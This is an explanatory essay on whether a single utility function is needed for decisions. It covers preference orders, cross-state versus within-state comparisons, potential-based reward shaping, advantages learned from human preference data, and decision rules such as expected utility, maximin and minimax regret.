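# Can a single utility function represent everything a decision-maker needs to compare actions?

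## States, actions, preference orders and utility functions

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, company or computer program, chooses or ought to choose among its options. The field's standard tool is the utility function, which assigns a real number to each option so that better options get higher numbers. The agent can then choose the option with the highest number. Economists model consumers this way, and computer scientists use utility functions or similar functions to specify what a program should pursue. Because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, a single utility function ranks every option against every other. An old question is whether a decision-maker needs such a complete ranking, or perhaps needs something that a single number cannot supply. The question is difficult partly because neighbouring fields use the same few words in slightly different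 ways.

Take a doctor who treats one illness. The illness has a mild form and a severe form, and the doctor can prescribe a drug, operate, or wait. The two conditions are the *states*, a state being the situation in which an agent acts. The treatments are the *actions*, the options open to the agent in a state. Suppose the doctor's utilities are these:

| | Drug | Wait | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
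| Mild | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Severe | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Two states and three actions make six state-action pairs, which the utilities rank from giving the drug to a mild patient (9) down to waiting with a severe one (1). Comparing the drug with waiting for a mild patient is a *within-state comparison*, because both actions are available in the same state. Comparing surgery on a mild patient (7) with surgery on a severe one (5) is a *cross-state comparison*. The six pairs yield fifteen comparisons, six within a state and nine across states. It is debatable how useful the cross-state comparisons are to the doctor.

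### Preference relations and orders

A *preference relation* specifies which options an agent considers at least as good as which others. An option can be anything the agent compares, such as an action, a pair of a state and an action, or a gamble. A ≽ B usually means "A is at least as good as B". The agent *strictly prefers* A to B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, as a doctor may prefer giving a mild patient the drug to waiting. When both hold, the agent is *indifferent*, as most people are between two identical packets of the same pill. When neither holds, the two options are *incomparable*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

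Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent lacks a strict preference and might pick either option. The statistician Leonard Savage devised a test to tell indifference from preference, and it also helps here. Savage (1972) wrote in *Foundations of Statistics* that if a person is indifferent between two acts, attaching an arbitrarily small bonus to one of them should tip the decision towards it. A small bonus would presumably not settle the choice between the pyramids and the panda. Savage admitted that the test is somewhat circular, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus, but he thought it better than asking people to introspect.

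A preference relation is *complete* if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. The preferences in the doctor's table are complete because any two entries can be ranked. A relation is *transitive* if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. For a mild patient, the drug is at least as good as waiting and waiting is at least as good as surgery, so the drug must be at least as good as surgery. Transitivity also applies to indifference, where it is more demanding. Someone who likes unsweetened coffee might be offered a thousand cups, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the one before. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups. If she therefore calls each neighbouring pair equally good but clearly prefers the first cup to the last, her preferences are not transitive.

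A transitive relation on which every option is at least as good as itself is a *preorder*. A *total order* is a preorder that is also complete, with ties allowed, such as the ranking of all six pairs in the table. A *partial order* is a preorder that may leave some options unranked against each other. A doctor who ranks the three treatments for mild patients, and separately for severe patients, but has no view on how options in one list compare with those in the other, has a partial order. These names vary by author. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2* calls our total order a "total preorder", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls it a "weak order", and Savage calls it a "simple ordering". Many mathematicians reserve "total order" and "partial order" for rankings without ties.

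Savage's basic relation was "is not preferred to". Under that reading completeness is almost automatic, because nobody can prefer f to g and also g to f. Incomparability then violates transitivity instead. Suppose a patient cannot rank surgery against radiotherapy, and still cannot when the surgeon lowers the fee by a dollar. The cheaper surgery is not preferred to radiotherapy, and radiotherapy is not preferred to surgery at the full fee. Transitivity would then imply that the cheaper surgery is not preferred to the same surgery at the full fee, which is false. So two authors can both assume "completeness" and mean different things by it. Savage considered using a partial ordering to express feelings of indecision. He guessed that it would prove "a blind alley", but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question.

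Whether preferences are complete also depends on what a preference is. Many economists take preferences to be just choices or dispositions to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that completeness then follows automatically if the agent must choose something. The textbook chapter *Preferences and Utility*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, justifies completeness similarly, on the grounds that an agent has to act and by acting explicitly or implicitly prefers one outcome to another. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. On their view, a doctor who settles a hard case by tossing a coin has chosen a treatment without judging it at least as good as the alternative, so the gap in the doctor's ranking remains.

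Gaps in a preference order also differ in kind. Some reflect only ignorance, and a little reflection or another look at the evidence would reveal the ranking the agent already has. Others could be filled in several ways, with nothing to determine which. There may also be gaps that no amount of thought will close, because the agent cannot compare the advantages of the two options on a common scale.

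### What the numbers mean

A utility function u *represents* a preference relation if, for every A and B, u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Equal numbers therefore mean indifference. Since any two numbers can be compared, a relation that leaves some pairs incomparable has no representation in this sense. Theorems establish which complete orders have one.

In the standard account, a utility function's numbers are derived from preferences, so they need not measure pleasure or anything else that exists before the preferences do. Nineteenth-century economists largely agreed that people seek pleasure, and they derived preference from it, holding that a person prefers X to Y because X yields more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should restrict themselves to comparisons. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar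 Morgenstern in 1944, then found ways to recover magnitudes by constructing the numbers from preferences.

How much information such numbers carry depends on how the author built them. If a utility function is only *ordinal*, only the ranking matters. Replacing the doctor's 9, 8, 7, 5, 3 and 1 with 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 changes nothing, and neither does replacing the 9 with 9,000. Ordinal utilities are therefore unsuitable for averaging, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with two gambles, each with two equally likely results. The first gamble's results have utilities of 2 and 4, for an average of 3, and the second's have utilities of 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 preserves the ranking of the four results but increases the second gamble's average to 5, which puts it ahead of the first.

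*Cardinal* content includes the ratios of differences between utilities. For the doctor, choosing the drug over waiting gains one unit with a mild patient, and choosing surgery over the drug gains two units with a severe patient. If the numbers are cardinal, the second gain is twice as large as the first. Multiplying every entry by 10 and adding 5 preserves this ratio, since the gains become 10 and 20. In general, replacing a cardinal utility function u with a·u + b, for any positive a and any b, preserves its content. Similarly, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the readings, but a rise in temperature that was twice as large as another still is.

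The usual way to measure cardinal content is with lotteries. A *lottery* is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. For example, a traveller might like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we vary the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That is 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. This method makes the substantial assumption that she values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. In the doctor's table, the 5 for operating on a severe patient is halfway between the worst entry, 1, and the best, 9. If these numbers are cardinal, the doctor is indifferent between that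 outcome and a fair coin toss between the worst and the best.

Even cardinal utilities leave a lot out. Their zero point is arbitrary, so the 1 for waiting with a severe patient does not mean that waiting is even slightly good. Comparing different people's utilities also requires further assumptions, because a second doctor with an identical table might care far more or far less about the outcomes.

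### Two meanings of "state"

Tables with states down one side and actions along the other appear in two bodies of work that mean different things by "state".

In a sequential decision problem, the agent knows the state when it acts. The doctor reads the test result, sees that the patient has the severe form, and picks a treatment. The world then moves to a new state, perhaps at random, and the agent acts again. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. The doctor can know the state without knowing the future, since the drug may not work. The state can even include the fact that the agent doesn't know something. For example, a doctor can know that she is in the state "feverish patient, cause unknown".

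In classical decision theory, the state is what the agent does not know. Savage defined it as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". In his example, a man finishing an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be good or rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If he breaks it into the bowl, he gets a six-egg omelet if it is good, or no omelet and five ruined eggs if it is rotten. If he uses the saucer, he gets a six-egg or five-egg omelet and a saucer to wash. If he throws the egg away, he gets a five-egg omelet and wastes the sixth egg if it was good. The two states are that the sixth egg is good and that it is rotten, and an act is formally a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The man must choose one act without knowing which state is true.

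The doctor's table fits either reading. If a test has revealed the state, only one row applies, and the doctor can choose a different treatment for each row. The available treatments could also differ between rows. Without a test, the state is unknown, and the doctor must choose one column, which means the same treatment for every row. The 3 under "drug" is then the utility of the outcome if the doctor prescribes the drug and the patient has the severe form.

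Savage connected the two settings by proposing to treat the choice of a whole plan as a single decision. A doctor who will see a test result before treating can form a plan in advance, such as "drug if mild, surgery if severe". With three treatments and two states, there are nine such plans, compared with three options for a doctor without a test. Each of the nine plans becomes one act in Savage's sense. But he wrote that choosing one plan for the rest of one's life would be "utterly ridiculous", and that even a picnic or a game of chess is too much for anyone to plan in full. In practice, people isolate small problems and apply the method to those, and he knew of no sharp rule for isolating them.

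### Policies, rewards and action values

In the sequential setting, a *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, like the doctor's plan above. Some policies instead assign probabilities to several actions. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions such as mild, wait, severe, surgery. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, the agent also receives a number at each step, called the *reward*. The *reward function* is the rule that determines these numbers. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of its rewards. This sum is often discounted, so that a reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

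The *action value*, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose waiting with a mild patient brings a reward of 3.5 this week, the doctor's policy yields an expected total of 5 from next week on, and γ is 0.9. The action value of waiting is then 3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 8, the figure in the table. This value depends on the policy, so waiting today should have a lower value for a doctor who would handle the follow-up visit badly. Action values can also rank actions differently from immediate rewards, as when an operation makes this week miserable but the following years much better.

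### Three questions about one table

One number per pair may not be enough. A doctor might have preferences that seem sensible but that no such table could represent, perhaps because she cannot rank some treatments, or because she gives survival absolute priority over comfort. The table may also contain more than she needs. It ranks surgery for a mild patient above surgery for a severe one, but a doctor who always knows which patient she is treating never has to choose between those two. If a weaker ranking would be enough, what is the least it would have to contain for her to choose well, with or without the test result, and over a long series of visits?

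## Choosing in a known state: only actions in the same state are compared

A doctor who always knows which form of the illness she is treating can choose treatments using very crude numbers. For any rule she might follow, such as "drug if mild, surgery if severe", she can write 1 for the prescribed treatment and 0 for the other two in each row of her table. If she then picks the treatment with the highest number in the row that applies, she follows the rule exactly. This method works for any policy that names one action per state, however many states there are.

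It also works when the agent adds up rewards over time. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy is optimal under some reward function. The proof uses nearly the same numbers, with a reward of 0 for every action the policy might take and −1 for every other action. An agent that follows the policy gets a total reward of 0, which is the highest possible. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, it is the only optimal policy, because any other action gets a reward of −1.

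One number per pair is therefore enough to select any such policy, but this is a weak claim. Whoever writes down the 1s must already know what to do, so the numbers cannot help her decide. Knowing that a doctor maximizes some function of this sort also tells us nothing about her, since a careful doctor, a cruel one and one who picks treatments in alphabetical order all do. And the numbers fail when circumstances change. If the pharmacy runs out of the drug, the doctor's original figures still rank waiting with a mild patient (8) above operating (7), but the new figures give both 0. A utility function is enough in an interesting sense only if its numbers come from something besides the choices themselves or have some further use.

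### Counting the comparisons

The original table covers the case of the missing drug, but it contains much more than the doctor uses. Nine of its fifteen comparisons are across states and never come up when she prescribes. The imbalance grows quickly with the number of states. With 1,000 states and 4 actions in each, there are 4,000 state-action pairs and 7,998,000 comparisons, of which 6,000, less than 0.1%, are within a state. Ten times as many states would mean ten times as many within-state comparisons, but about a hundred times as many comparisons overall.

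Leaving ties aside, there are 720 ways to rank the doctor's six pairs. Twenty of them match her order of treatments for mild patients and her order for severe patients, and differ only in how they interleave the two lists. Eighty lead to the same two prescriptions as hers when every treatment is available, so someone watching her prescribe under that condition couldn't tell which of the eighty she had in mind.

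Adding 10 to every entry in the severe row makes the same point with numbers:

| | Drug | Wait | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Severe, original | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Severe, plus 10 | 13 | 11 | 15 |

Every mild entry used to beat every severe one, and now every severe entry beats every mild one, so all nine cross-state comparisons have reversed. The doctor still gives mild patients the drug and operates on severe ones. In general, let c(s) be any number that depends only on the state. Replacing u(s, a) with u(s, a) + c(s) changes no choice in a known state, because for any two actions a and b available in s,

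[u(s, a) + c(s)] − [u(s, b) + c(s)] = u(s, a) − u(s, b).

The constant can differ from state to state and can be as large as we like.

Optimal behaviour in sequential problems has the same structure. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies can be the complete set of optimal policies for some reward function if and only if it consists of every policy that always chooses from a fixed list of one or more best actions for each state. Such a list involves no comparison between actions in different states.

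Reinforcement learning has a standard way to remove the constant. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected total reward from following a given policy from that state onwards. The *advantage* of an action is its action value minus the value of the state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose the doctor's figures are action values under the best policy. The value of a state, V, is then the value of its best action, which is 9 for a mild patient and 5 for a severe one. In the mild state, the advantages of the drug, waiting and surgery are 0, −1 and −2. In the severe state, they are −2, −4 and 0. Adding 10 to every figure in the severe row also raises V(severe) by 10, to 15, so the advantages stay the same.

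Advantages also give one number per pair, so they still rank pairs across states, but now by how bad a mistake each action is. Waiting with a severe patient (−4) is a worse mistake than operating on a mild one (−2). This can matter even to a doctor who knows every patient's condition. Suppose a mild and a severe patient arrive together, and she has time to treat only one while the other waits. Treating the mild patient gives a total of 9 + 1 = 10, and treating the severe patient gives 8 + 5 = 13. If she adds up the two utilities, she should treat the severe patient. She has compared a gain of 1 in one state with a gain of 4 in the other. The added 10 would raise both totals equally, so it wouldn't change her decision. When she can treat only one patient, she therefore has to compare *gains* across states, but she still doesn't need to compare the utilities themselves, such as 9 and 5.

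### Good moves and good positions

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used the same point to argue for a different kind of learning program. Existing programs learned either a numerical value for every action or a policy that named a single best action in each state. Fürnkranz and colleagues considered the numerical values needlessly complex, because "precise utility degrees are actually not necessary for taking optimal actions". But a single recommendation contains no information about the alternatives, so the program has no sensible way to explore them. As a compromise, they proposed learning a ranking of the actions in each state. The case of the missing drug supports them, since the doctor can find the next-best option in a ranking but not in a single recommendation.

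Fürnkranz and colleagues also doubted that people could always supply meaningful numbers. They cited a medical study in which researchers assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death, a figure they considered arbitrary. In football, a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but it is hard to say by how much. People may also be able to compare actions before they can assign numbers to them. Looking a few moves ahead in a game can show that one move is probably better than another, long before anyone knows what either is worth.

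The main example is chess, where annotators use separate symbols for moves and for positions. Moves are rated from a blunder (??) to an excellent move (!!), and positions from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. Good moves tend to lead to good positions, but not always. An excellent move may be the only one that saves a player from immediate defeat and still leave her in a poor position, while a bad move may miss a checkmate and still leave her comfortably ahead. In one annotated game from the paper, Black was already in difficulty at move 13. The annotator marked Black's queen move as a mistake and a pawn move as somewhat better, although White would still have kept the upper hand, and a knight capture would have lost outright.

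In the terms above, a move's symbol resembles an advantage, and a position's symbol resembles the value of a state. Black has to choose among the moves available at move 13, so it doesn't help her that some move in a better position would be worth more. But chess also suggests an objection, because a player usually finds out which of two moves is better by comparing the positions they lead to, and those positions are different states.

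### Planning ahead

Suppose the doctor meets a patient who is healthy but at risk. If she gives a preventive treatment, the patient will get the mild form of the illness, and otherwise the severe form. She will treat the patient as well as she can in either case, so she compares the best entry in the mild row with the best entry in the severe row. Since 9 is more than 5, she chooses prevention. This comparison is across states, so the added 10 now matters. It would turn the 5 into 15, and she would let the patient become severely ill.

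The objection still holds when the outcome is uncertain. If untreated patients have a 60% chance of the mild form and a 40% chance of the severe one, doing nothing is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4. Prevention is then worthwhile as long as its cost and side effects total less than 1.6. With the added 10, doing nothing would be worth 11.4, and even free and painless prevention would seem worse than doing nothing.

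This is a good objection to the idea that cross-state comparisons are useless, but it applies only narrowly. The doctor compares only the values of the states that her present actions could lead to. She never has to compare waiting when a patient's illness is mild with giving the drug when it is severe. She also needs the comparison only while she is working out what prevention is worth. If we added a row to her table for the state "at risk", with 9 for prevention and 5 for doing nothing, she could again choose by comparing the values in a single row. Whether a decision-maker needs cross-state comparisons therefore depends on whether someone has already worked out the value of each action in her current state.

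### Changing the rewards without changing the best policy

If a colleague adds 10 to the severe row and leaves the "at risk" row alone, the doctor's decisions stay the same. If he also recomputes the "at risk" row, she stops recommending prevention. But he can add the 10, recompute everything and still preserve all her decisions if he adjusts the rewards correctly. This method comes from research on *reward shaping*, which adds extra rewards to guide a program towards its goal.

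Careless shaping can teach a program the wrong behaviour. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal, but did not punish it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it could collect the reward again on every lap (Klassen, 2016, lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

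Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. If the potential rises towards the goal, the bicycle gains by approaching and pays for it when it turns back, so it cannot profit from circling.

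Over a whole trajectory, almost everything cancels. The potential of each intermediate state counts once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure, and after discounting the two amounts are equal. Over T steps, the extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. For tasks that end, the standard remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). Every policy that starts in the same state then receives the same extra total, −Φ(first state), so the best policy stays the best. In each state s, every action value changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Klassen points out that this holds for any policy's action values, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.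 *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the "soft" action values of agents that choose partly at random shift in the same way.

To add 10 to the severe row by this method, the colleague sets Φ(severe) to −10 and every other potential to 0. With γ at 0.9, moving from "at risk" to "severe" now brings an extra reward of 0.9 × (−10) = −9. Doing nothing was worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 before the change, and it is still worth −9 + 0.9 × 15 = 4.5 afterwards. Prevention is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 both times, so the doctor still chooses it. The penalty for entering the severe state exactly cancels the improvement in that state's value. So even a doctor who plans needs only to compare what follows from prevention with what follows from doing nothing, and many tables besides the one with 9 and 5 would let her do that.

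Ng, Harada and Russell also proved, conversely, that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all, may lead to a worse policy unless we know more about the environment. Adding a state-dependent constant to a finished table of action values therefore doesn't affect which action is chosen, but a designer who adds one to a reward function has to offset it elsewhere.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed how this works for programs that are still learning. A program that keeps its estimated action values in a table can add Φ(s) to its starting estimates instead of receiving the extra rewards. Given the same experiences, it makes the same updates as a program that receives them. It also makes the same choices if they depend only on differences between action values within a state. Wiewiora observed that almost all policies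 used in reinforcement learning meet this condition, including the *greedy* policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate.

The starting constants still affect how fast such a program learns, because each time it acts, it uses its estimate for the new state to revise its estimate for the old one. Learning therefore involves comparisons across states, even though the program only ever chooses between actions in the same state. If the constants are too low, the time it needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, but the growth is only polynomial when they are optimistic and the environment has no chance events.

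If the potential Φ(s) is the value of s under the best policy, the new action values Q(s, a) − Φ(s) are the advantages, and the value of every state becomes zero. An agent with these rewards does not have to plan, because the action with the highest immediate reward is also the best in the long run. But the designer would already have to know the value of every state to set these rewards.

### Learning the numbers from comparisons

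Designers may sometimes learn such numbers from people without realizing it. To train a chatbot, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person's choice between answers y and z to a prompt x depends on the difference between their scores:

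P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, z) − r(x, y))).

When a reward model scores answers to prompts, the prompt is the state and the answers are the actions. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) explains that adding a constant c(x) to the scores of all the answers to one prompt doesn't change the probability that one of those answers is preferred to another. The comparisons cannot determine these constants, so two reward models might fit the data equally well but disagree about whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another.

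Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, studied a more general case, in which people compare two short stretches of behaviour that may start in different states. Most researchers assume that people prefer the stretch with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues think people are more likely to judge each stretch by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, which they call its *regret*. The regret of a single step is V(s) − Q(s, a) under the best policy, which is the negative of the advantage. In one of their examples, every step has a reward of −1 and both stretches have a total reward of −2, so someone who looked only at total reward would have no preference between them. However, one stretch is optimal and has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4.

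If people do judge by regret, a program that learns from their comparisons is learning the advantage, even if its designers believe it is learning a reward. If the designers then use the advantage as a reward, the optimal policies are, in the ideal case, the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. The best actions in each state have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative advantage, so an agent can collect at most 0 in total, which it does by taking a best action every time. The designers don't need to run a planning algorithm, because the agent can just take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

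The program learns only an estimate, so the highest number in a state might be 0.3 or −0.2. This makes no difference to an agent that takes the highest number in its current state, but it can be disastrous for one that adds the numbers up. If that agent can go round a loop with a positive total, it will keep going round and never finish its task. If every loop has a negative total, it will try to finish even when it ought to carry on. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 runs, and the researchers' hypothesis about loops correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. When the researchers subtracted the highest number in each state from all the numbers in that state, so that the maximum was always 0, the difference between the two kinds of agent disappeared.

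These experiments simulated the preferences of people who judge by regret, so the results show what would follow if people judged that way. For evidence that they do, Knox and colleagues rely on their own earlier work, in which the regret model fitted a set of human preferences better than the total-reward model did.

Their account would also explain an odd practice in chatbot training. Conversations have many turns, yet developers usually train the chatbot to maximize the score of each answer by itself, ignoring later turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, because an advantage already accounts for the rest of the conversation. Developers could keep the same code and would only have to interpret it differently.

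Later papers have refined the idea of regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that if two stretches of behaviour start in the same state, the value of that state cancels when we subtract one regret from the other, much as a prompt's constant does. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that earlier researchers wrongly treated the optimal advantage and negative regret as the same thing. The optimal advantage of waiting with a patient assumes that the doctor does everything right from then on. Negative regret, as the paper defines it, depends on the policy the doctor actually follows, which may include a botched follow-up visit. A program that mistakes her behaviour for optimal behaviour will misread people's judgments of it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses negative regret to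 train language models, on the grounds that people judge an answer against better ones they can imagine in the same context. If that is right, much of the feedback people give already compares actions within the same state.

### Whether the extra comparisons do any harm

Someone could accept the counting argument and still see no reason to give up utility functions. A doctor who knows her patient's condition can ignore the cross-state comparisons, and the numbers are a convenient way to store the comparisons she does need. In the example with 1,000 states, 4,000 numbers replace 6,000 within-state comparisons and ensure that her preferences in each state are complete and transitive. For her own prescriptions, this reply seems right, because a comparison she never uses cannot lead her to the wrong treatment.

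Problems arise when developers use reward models to select training data, often by taking the highest-scoring answers from a large pool that covers many prompts. They are then comparing state-action pairs across prompts, so the selection depends on the constant added to each prompt's scores, which comparisons within a prompt do not determine. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models on 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the highest-scoring 30% of answers gave an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted the average score of separate reference answers to each prompt from that prompt's scores. This preserved every ranking within a prompt, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers and lowered their average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

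The harm from the subtraction is a little surprising, because three of the six models, including the one with the largest drop, had learned from pairwise comparisons, which don't force the constants to be informative. The constants were informative here anyway, but developers cannot count on that. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained their own models, including the average human rating for each prompt in the training improved selection. At the larger of two model sizes, the models trained without these averages were slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs right against 75.3%), but the answers they selected from the whole pool had an average rating 0.118 points lower.

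A hospital manager could misuse the doctor's table in the same way. He might see 8 for waiting with a mild patient and 5 for operating on a severe one, and wrongly conclude that the hospital does more good by leaving mild patients alone than by operating on severe ones. For a severe patient, surgery is 4 points better than waiting, while for a mild one, waiting is 1 point worse than the drug. He would be relying on the difference between the two rows, which the doctor never had to get right to prescribe well.

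## Choosing when the state is unknown: what each decision rule compares

Someone leaving home has to decide whether to take an umbrella before she knows whether it will rain. Like the doctor without a test result, she must choose one action for both states, so she has to weigh what happens in one against what happens in the other. Suppose that rain and sun are equally likely and that her utilities are these:

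| | Umbrella | No umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5 | 0 |
| Sun | 6 | 10 |

One action *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Neither action dominates here, because the umbrella is better in rain and worse in sun, so she needs another rule to choose. *Expected utility* ranks actions by their average utility, weighted by the probabilities of the states. The umbrella ranks higher, with 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5 against 5 for going without. *Maximin* ranks actions by their worst outcome, and the umbrella again ranks higher (5 against 0).

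*Minimax regret* selects the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is, as before, the shortfall from the best action in the same state. Going without an umbrella has a regret of 5 in rain and 0 in sun, while taking one has a regret of 0 in rain and 4 in sun. The largest regret is 4 with the umbrella and 5 without it, so this rule also selects the umbrella.

### Three changes to the numbers

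The three rules agree on this table but disagree once we change some of the numbers. Each cell below lists the umbrella's score, the score for going without, and the choice. For regret, lower scores are better.

| | Expected utility | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 5.5, 5: umbrella | 4, 5: umbrella | 5, 0: umbrella |
| Add 20 to both rain entries | 15.5, 15: umbrella | 4, 5: umbrella | 6, 10: none |
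| Halve the original rain entries | 4.25, 5: none | 4, 2.5: none | 2.5, 0: umbrella |
| Raise the original 10 to 12 | 5.5, 6: none | 6, 5: none | 5, 0: umbrella |

Adding 20 makes any outcome in rain better than any outcome in sun. A maximin chooser now worries only about sun and leaves the umbrella at home. The other two rules are unaffected because they use only differences within a state, where the 20 cancels just as the doctor's added 10 did. For expected utility, the difference between two actions a and b is

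Σ p(s) [u(s, a) − u(s, b)],

where p(s) is the probability of state s and the sum runs over all the states.

Halving the rain entries shrinks the umbrella's advantage in rain from 5 to 2.5 and leaves its disadvantage in sun at 4. Expected utility and regret compare these two differences, so both switch away from the umbrella. Maximin stays with the umbrella, but only because the entry that mattered was 0, and half of 0 is still 0. The last change, raising the 10 to 12, is a fairer test because it keeps all four entries in the same order and changes only the distances between them, which maximin never uses.

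| Rule | Order within each state | Order across states | Sizes of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Expected utility | Needed | Not needed | Needed, on a common scale |
| Minimax regret | Needed | Not needed | Needed, on a common scale |
| Maximin | Needed | Needed | Not needed |

So expected utility, the rule people most often associate with utility functions, requires comparing the size of the umbrella's advantage in rain with the size of its disadvantage in sun. It doesn't require comparing a wet day with an umbrella to a sunny day with one. Utility can therefore have a different zero in each state, but its unit must be the same in both.

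This holds only if her action does not affect the weather. If one action makes rain more likely than another does, the constants no longer cancel. With 20 added to the rain entries, an action that raised the chance of rain from 1/2 to 3/4 would gain 5 points from the added 20 alone. The doctor considering preventive treatment had the same problem, since her choice affected which state came next.

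### Regret and the other options

John Milnor formalized the first of these changes as *column linearity*, the condition that adding the same constant to every action's utility in one state should never change the choice. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, recounts Milnor's proof that only expected utility with equal probabilities satisfies this condition and a few others.

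Minimax regret satisfies column linearity but breaks another condition, that a new option shouldn't change how the old ones compare. Suppose our chooser could also go out in sandals and no coat, with a utility of −2 in rain and 12 in sun. The best action in sun is now worth 12, so the umbrella's largest regret rises to 6. The largest regret is still 5 for going without an umbrella, and it is 7 for the sandals. She therefore switches to leaving the umbrella behind, even though she doesn't choose the sandals. Under expected utility and maximin, she still takes the umbrella. Someone who uses minimax regret has to know the best available action in every state, even to compare two other actions.

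A decision-maker can calculate regrets without comparing utility levels across states, but justifying their use by the usual axioms requires a few such comparisons. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, consider a firm whose profits in a recession are always lower than in a boom. One project yields 0 in the recession and 20 in the boom, and another yields 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second project, giving up 10 in the boom to gain 1 in the recession, while minimax regret selects the first. Puppe and Schlag prove that if the possible payoffs in the two states do not overlap, the usual axioms no longer single out either rule. Rules based only on boom payoffs, or only on recession payoffs, would satisfy them too. The axioms single out minimax regret only if the best possible outcome in each state is better than the worst possible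 outcome in every other.

### Maximin and the total order

In *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997) treat each of these rules as a decision criterion that takes a utility function on state-action pairs and the set of states the agent considers possible, and returns a ranking of the actions. For the doctor, the set might be "mild" alone, "severe" alone, or both if she has no test. Brafman and Tennenholtz use whole-number utilities for convenience, but remark that for maximin "a mapping to any pre-ordered set would do".

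Maximin doesn't need numbers, but in general it does need a total order over all the action-state pairs. A preorder may leave some pairs unranked, and if an agent can't rank an umbrella in rain against an umbrella in sun, "the worst outcome of taking the umbrella" may not refer to any outcome. Brafman and Tennenholtz's longer journal article, *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, specifies a *totally* preordered set.

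For a single decision based on the umbrella table, a maximin chooser who knows the order within each state needs only one of the four comparisons across states. She must decide whether getting wet (0) is worse than carrying an umbrella in the sun (6), then avoid the action that could lead to the worse outcome. The other comparisons matter because she might face different options. For any two outcomes in different states, we can imagine two actions whose worst outcomes are those two. The maximin choice then depends only on how those outcomes rank.

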